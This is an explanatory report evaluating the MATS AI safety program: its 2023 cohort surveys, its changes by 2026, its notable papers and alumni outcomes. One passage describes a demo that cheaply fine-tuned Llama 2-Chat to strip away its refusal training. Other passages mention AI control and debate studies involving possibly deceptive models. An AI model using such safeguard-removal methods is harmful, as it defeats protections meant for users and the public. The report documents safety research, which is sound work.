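| Mentors' support for scholars continuing | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| Technical skill | 7.2 for improvement over the summer they would otherwise have had | +1.53 |
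| Breadth of knowledge | +1.75 | +1.93 |
| Research taste | 6.9 for improvement | +1.35 |
| Theory of change | 5.9 for improvement | +1.25 |
| Change in professional contacts (median) | +4.5 | +5 |

The differences are small. The recommendation score (NPS) rose by five points, which in a group of 60 could come from three people answering 9 instead of 8. MATS had also changed the stipend, coaching, teaching, office and length of the program at the same time, and 16 of the 23 mentors were new. Even if the improvement had been large, the staff could not have known which change had worked, or whether the winter scholars would have rated any program higher.

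The summer and winter skill ratings come from different questions. In winter, the staff measured technical skill, taste and theory of change with before-and-after ratings, as they had already done for breadth. This method is better than the summer one because it allows scholars to report getting worse, but a winter gain of 1.53 cannot be compared with a summer answer of 7.2.

Even the breadth ratings are hard to compare, because the summer scholars gave their first rating soon after finishing Alignment 201, which most of the winter scholars had not taken as part of MATS. The winter cohort may therefore have started with lower ratings and had more room to improve.

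Mentors also answered different questions in summer and winter when rating their support for scholars continuing. In summer, a 5 meant the mentor was on the fence about the research, while in winter it meant the mentor moderately preferred that the scholar continue. An average of 8.1 should therefore mean stronger support in winter, but mentors may have paid little attention to the labels and given good scholars an 8.

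More scholars named funding as an obstacle at the end of the winter program than at the start, whereas in summer the number had fallen. The staff suggested, as a possible reason, that fewer mentors had hired their scholars straight after the program. They also noted that scholars who had just received a stipend might not think of money as an obstacle when they arrived.

### The program by late 2026

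The staff attributed the programming test, Research Management and the cut in seminars to the summer report. Later changes had other origins or have no documented connection to it. For example, the winter retrospective proposed an advisory board to help choose mentors. By winter 2024–25, according to *MATS mentor selection*, MATS chose advisors, who chose mentors, who chose scholars.

MATS is now much larger. It says it planned its summer 2026 program for 120 fellows, as it now calls scholars, and 100 mentors. In 2023 there were four scholars for every mentor, so the number of mentors has grown much faster. Many mentors now work in teams, however, so each fellow does not necessarily get more than three times as much attention. MATS also moved from two cohorts a year to three to increase its capacity to train researchers, and scheduled its first autumn cohort for 28 September to 4 December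 2026.

The program's name has also changed. Kidd, now chief executive, gives it as Machine Alignment, Transparency, and Security Research, which keeps the old initials. MATS's *Find your fit in AI safety research* describes the seven tracks applicants can choose from: empirical research, theory, strategy and forecasting, policy and governance, systems security, biosecurity, and founding and field-building. The biosecurity track and the founding and field-building track, which is for people starting new organizations or programs, were new in autumn 2026.

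MATS now does more central testing of applicants before mentors get involved. For the January 2027 cohort, it asked all applicants to submit written answers and take a 20-minute test of numerical, probabilistic and spatial reasoning. Those who advanced in the empirical track then took one or two standard assessments of research taste and technical skill, including a coding test of three to five hours. Applicants ranked the streams they wanted, mentors ranked the applicants, and MATS used both rankings to match applicants with mentors.

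This would address two weaknesses of the 2023 process, whether or not MATS intended it to. Mentors no longer have to sort through every application, and applicants can get through the first stage without spending ten hours on a research problem. Applicants may still face long work tests later, but by then they know they have a reasonable chance of being accepted.

The Extension Phase has changed the most. In summer 2023, 25 of the 60 scholars stayed for about three and a half months. By January 2026, according to MATS (2026), about 75% of fellows were continuing for 6 to 12 months, and extensions accounted for about 60% of fellows' total time in the program. The acceptance rate for extension applicants has hardly changed, from 76% in summer 2023 to about 80% in recent cohorts. The recent continuation and acceptance rates imply that more than nine in ten fellows now apply, compared with just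 over half in summer 2023.

MATS bases these decisions on mentors' endorsements and a double-blind review of fellows' written plans and presentations. The blind review should reduce favoritism, though the mentor's opinion still counts.

In August 2026, MATS also launched a Residency for experienced researchers, which lasts 6 to 24 months and takes up to 30 people a year. One track is for people moving into AI safety from related fields, another offers a two-year research post, and a third supports founders of new research agendas or organizations. The first residents are due to start in early 2027.

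MATS has received much more funding to pay for this growth. The cash donations listed in its *Financial Transparency* total about $6.2 million for 2024 and $20.9 million for 2025, although some of the 2025 money may be for later years. When raising funds for 2026, Kidd said each additional fellow would cost $40,800.

The staff hoped in 2023 to find other donors, but MATS has since grown more dependent on its largest funder. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, provided about two-thirds of the cash donations in 2024. In 2025, it and Good Ventures, the foundation whose money it mainly distributes, provided about 96%.

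## What the cohort researched and where alumni went

About a third of the summer 2023 projects involved evals or demos, which test for or demonstrate dangerous abilities or tendencies in AI models. About a fifth involved mechanistic interpretability. These shares are approximate because they come from the closing symposium, where some scholars did not present and some projects fell into more than one category.

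One of the demos shows why such projects suit a short program. It needed little money, and its result was easy to understand. Simon Lermen, a scholar, worked with Charlie Rogers-Smith and the mentor Jeffrey Ladish on Llama 2-Chat, a language model that Meta had trained to refuse harmful requests. They trained it further to undo this. According to MATS's list of the cohort's papers, they spent less than $200 and used a single graphics processor, and the largest version of the model then refused only about 1% of requests on two standard tests.

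### Legible work and neglected ideas

A reader on LessWrong thought this mix of topics partly confirmed a worry about "Goodharting", or pursuing a measurable stand-in for a goal until it no longer serves the goal. Evals and interpretability tend to give quick feedback and results that outsiders can judge. A program that favors those qualities may neglect speculative ideas that few others are working on. Asked what shares they would expect without Goodharting, the reader guessed that these topics would have half as much or less, especially evals and demos.

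The staff replied that MATS was mainly a program for prosaic alignment, which tries to align AI systems built with roughly today's methods, so most of its research should be of that kind. They believed that projects which often "touch reality" usually did the most to reduce the risk of a catastrophe. They supported speculative work mainly as a hedge, and because it might help the field find a new paradigm. They also listed emerging or neglected areas that the cohort had worked on:

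- agent foundations, the theory of goal-directed agents
- simulator theory, which treats language models as simulators of the characters they write
- cooperation and conflict among several AI systems
- activation engineering, which changes a model's behavior by editing its internal activity
- "cyborgism", in which people use language models as close partners in research

This list shows that MATS supported speculative work, but not how much. The staff also cited their funders' preferences and how few mentors they had turned away. Those points explain part of the mix, but the executive team allocated places among the mentors, so it could have changed the mix without rejecting any of them. The critic offered no evidence that anyone had chosen a topic because it was easy to show off. If scholars had been chasing legible results, fewer of them might have finished the summer worried about their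 publication record.

The balance changed the following winter, when 52% of symposium talks were about interpretability and 37% were about mechanistic interpretability in particular. The staff decided that mechanistic interpretability had taken up too much of the program, so for summer 2024 they planned to reduce its share and add more evals, scalable oversight (ways to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors) and AI control (ways to stay safe even if a model is working against its operators). They estimated that only about 500 people did technical AI safety research, so a program with some 60 scholars could change the makeup of the field.

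MATS also included at least four governance mentors in summer 2024. These changes addressed the critic's general concern about variety, but the staff wanted to expand evals, the area the critic had most wanted to reduce.

In December 2026, Pranjal Garg applied the same question to more programs in *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, sorting projects and mentor streams from MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp by theme. Garg treats each project as the field's bet on which topics to train its next researchers in. Counts like these can show which topics are crowded, but not whether a neglected topic deserves more people, which was the real disagreement in 2023.

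### Three papers

Two scholars, Callum McDougall and Cody Rushing, wrote *Copy Suppression* with Arthur Conmy, Thomas McGrath and their mentor Neel Nanda. In the blog post *Copy Suppression and SERI MATS 2023*, Rushing describes it as a first paper, written as part of the summer cohort and submitted to ICLR, a major machine learning conference.

The team studied one attention head, a component that moves information between positions in a text, in the language model GPT-2 Small. They found that it mainly suppresses predictions of words that have already appeared. If a text has mentioned Paris and the model's earlier layers predict "Paris" as the next word, the head makes "Paris" less likely. This reduces naive copying and brings the model's confidence closer to its actual accuracy. This behavior also explained why earlier researchers, who had studied narrow tasks, kept finding heads that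 seemed to favor the wrong answer.

The team worked out how the head does this by examining the model's weights, and copy suppression explained 76.9% of the head's effect. They believed this was the most complete description so far of any single component of a language model. The finding also helped explain self-repair, in which later parts of a model compensate when researchers disable an earlier part. If they disable a component that copies too much, the head has nothing left to suppress, so the output changes less than expected. Copy suppression accounted for 39% of self-repair on one narrow task.

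Five people had explained about three-quarters of the effect of one of GPT-2 Small's 144 attention heads. Their paper was a success by the standards of mechanistic interpretability, but it also showed how much work a complete explanation of even a small model would take. By September 2026, MATS counted 60 citations of it.

Leading teams have since moved away from trying to explain models completely. In December 2025, Nanda, Conmy, McDougall and five colleagues wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems more directly relevant to safety, where it could measure progress empirically. Lindsey (2026) described a similar shift at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*, towards work likely to help with safety within about 18 months. This was partly because newer models can do more of their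 reasoning without writing it down, which makes reading their output a less reliable way to catch problems.

These shifts give some support to what MATS said in 2023 about contact with reality. By the program's own standard, the summer spent on *Copy Suppression* still wasn't wasted, since three of the paper's five authors helped explain DeepMind's change of direction. Rushing followed the paper with a study of self-repair in larger, more varied models, and later worked on AI control with Redwood Research, a safety research organization.

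*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* deals with scalable oversight. Akbir Khan and colleagues, including the scholars John Hughes and Dan Valentine and their mentor Ethan Perez, asked whether a judge who knows less than an AI model can get truthful answers from it. They gave strong models the information needed to answer questions and withheld it from the judges, who were either weaker models or people. Two strong models then argued for different answers, and the judge chose between those answers.

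| Judge | Accuracy without debate | Accuracy with debate |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker language models | 48% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 88% |

Accuracy rose by 28 percentage points for both kinds of judge. When the team optimized the debaters to be more persuasive, judges became better at identifying the truth, even though persuasive debaters might also be expected to deceive people more effectively. The main doubt is how far these results apply to more capable AI. These judges lacked information, which a debater can supply by pointing to the relevant facts. A person judging a far more capable system might have all the facts and still be unable to follow the argument.

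MATS lists the paper under summer 2023 and counted 244 citations for it. Elsewhere, MATS credits the summer 2024 cohort with contributing to an unnamed paper on debate that won a best paper award at ICML 2024, another major machine learning conference. This is very probably the same paper. ICML took place in July 2024, when the 2024 scholars were midway through their program, so the paper more likely came from the 2023 cohort.

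The third paper came from one of the areas that the staff had called emerging. Nina Panickssery, a scholar under Evan Hubinger, published *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* as a result of the program, according to MATS. The paper is about activation engineering, in which researchers collect a model's internal activity on contrasting examples of a behavior, then add the difference back in while the model is running to get more or less of that behavior. The paper won an Outstanding Paper Award at ACL 2024, a leading conference on language processing, and Panickssery later took a research job at Anthropic. Here a speculative area produced legible work within a year, so speculative and legible research are less opposed than the LessWrong exchange might suggest, though a single award can't settle what the right portfolio was.

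### Do a few scholars account for most of the impact?

One reader suspected that a handful of scholars and the top one to three research outputs accounted for most of the impact, and asked the staff which papers and scholars stood out. The reader argued that potential donors would care much more about whether the research was good and whether the program was producing impactful people than about average survey ratings.

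Rocket and colleagues deliberately left out an analysis of scholars' research and careers. They explained that no one can judge these until about 3 to 12 months after the program, so they saved the analysis for a separate report.

Another comment in the exchange challenged this reasoning. It argued that careers take years to evaluate, but good, original research from the summer is available immediately and strongly suggests that its author will do more. It noted exceptions, such as a scholar whose mentor had handed them a ready-made project. But if a whole cohort produced nothing useful and original, it said, the staff should at least consider changing the program. This seems right, and the staff could have named a few promising projects without ranking people. But they had reason to be cautious, because 25 of the 60 scholars were still working on their projects in the Extension Phase.

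Citations now offer a rough answer for the research. MATS lists 18 papers under summer 2023, with a total of 3,857 citations by September 2026. The two most cited have more than half of them:

1,062 (*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*) + 924 (*Representation Engineering*) = 1,986

1,986 ÷ 3,857 ≈ 51%

The median paper has 56. The list leaves out Panickssery's paper, but one more paper probably wouldn't change the pattern much. By this measure, the reader was right that a few outputs dominate.

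It is harder to say how much of this MATS caused. *Representation Engineering* has 21 authors, and MATS names two of them as its scholars. The paper on sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into features that people can interpret more easily, has five authors, and MATS names one. The other authors might have written much the same papers without the program. Citations also measure attention from other researchers, which is only loosely related to making AI safer.

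Among alumni of all cohorts, founders are the clearest candidates for the long tail. Marius Hobbhahn, who took part in the winter 2022–23 cohort and runs the safety organization Apollo Research, told MATS that Apollo almost certainly would not exist without the program. If that is true, this one case may matter more than dozens of ordinary careers. A survey that counts each person equally won't show that difference.

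### What alumni were doing in 2024

In early to mid 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four cohorts, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023, and 72 people, or 46%, responded. MATS pooled the cohorts, so the results do not show how the summer 2023 scholars compared with the rest. Those scholars had also had the least time to find work.

Among respondents, 78% were doing alignment work, including 49% who were working or interning on alignment or control and 29% who were doing alignment research independently. The 29% figure is harder to interpret because independent research can mean anything from a well-funded project to a gap between jobs. One respondent had been applying for AI safety positions for years, found short-term grants too stressful, and had begun to doubt that they would have much impact.

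More than half of the alumni did not answer, and the survey cannot show what they were doing. It does allow a calculation of the lowest and highest possible shares:

72 ÷ 0.46 ≈ 157 alumni, so about 85 did not answer

78% of 72 ≈ 56 respondents in alignment work

If none of the others did alignment work: 56 ÷ 157 ≈ 36%

If all of them did: (56 + 85) ÷ 157 ≈ 90%

Neither extreme is likely. People who have left a field are probably less likely to answer a survey about their progress in it, so the true share was probably below 78%. If non-respondents were half as likely as respondents to be doing alignment work, the share for all alumni would be about 57%, still a majority.

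Among respondents, 54% had applied for a job and got past the first round of interviews. Of those who gave details, 64% had accepted an offer. Respondents most often credited MATS with improving their research or technical skills (49%) and with giving them credentials employers could recognize (38%).

Since starting MATS, 68% of respondents had published alignment research. The most common publication was a LessWrong post (45%), which doesn't require peer review, so the 68% is not a count of people with academic papers. 78% said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. This result is hard to use because it combines the two answers, and "possibly" is a weak claim. Only 8% said MATS had made the quality of their work "much higher".

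MATS also asked alumni whether the program had harmed any of the outcomes they reported. Many said no, but others described drawbacks. Two thought they might have become better programmers or engineers elsewhere. Another said the research proposal and a short talk had taken quite a bit of time away from research. One had slightly strained their relationship with a PhD supervisor by leaving to work on something unrelated. Another found the whole experience slightly negative. It made them feel they had no place in the AI safety community and slowed their involvement in it, though they did not put all the blame on MATS. The staff published a selection of these comments without saying how many people had made similar ones. People with bad experiences may also have been less likely to respond.

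Some alumni took jobs that make AI more capable, which many people in the field regard as a drawback. MATS first listed five such alumni, then corrected the number to three because two had not completed the program before winter 2023–24. Two of the three described working at Anthropic on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a very large body of text, although one of them also worked on alignment. The third was working on "AI safety-boosting startups" at an incubator, so the category does not cleanly separate helpful work from harmful work.

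The correction also shows how much the survey's results depended on who had answered. The statistics put capabilities work at 1.4%, or one person in 72, because two of the three alumni doing it responded only in September 2024, too late to be counted. Including them raises the share to three in 74, or about 4%, which is still small but nearly three times the original figure.

### The figures in 2026

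By November 2026, MATS reported that 75% of its alumni from before 2026 were working in "AI alignment, transparency, and security". In August, it had reported 80% for all alumni. It does not explain how it calculated either figure. The drop could mean that some people had left the field, but MATS may also have changed its method or left out the most recent alumni, many of whom would still have been in extensions.

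The 75% figure and the 78% figure from 2024 measure different things. The 2024 figure is the share of survey respondents doing alignment work, while the newer one covers a broader category that includes security. The newer figure would be much better evidence if MATS looked up what every former scholar was doing, but if it relied on replies, it would also leave out alumni who didn't respond.

MATS also reports more than 215 publications over the past four years, with more than 17,000 citations and an h-index of 59, meaning that 59 of them have at least 59 citations each. It doesn't say what counts as a publication or how much a scholar must have contributed to one. This matters because MATS credits the summer 2023 cohort with *The WMDP Benchmark*, a test of hazardous knowledge in language models, but names only one of the paper's more than 50 authors as a scholar.

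The 18 papers listed under summer 2023 account for more than a fifth of those citations, although the cohort made up about 11% of the 527 researchers MATS had trained by August 2026. Papers from 2023 have had longer to collect citations than later ones, so their high share does not show that the cohort was unusually good.

Former scholars now work at AI companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, at the UK government's AI Security Institute, and at smaller research groups including Redwood Research and METR. MATS lists these employers but doesn't say how many alumni each has hired or how many of those alumni work on safety.
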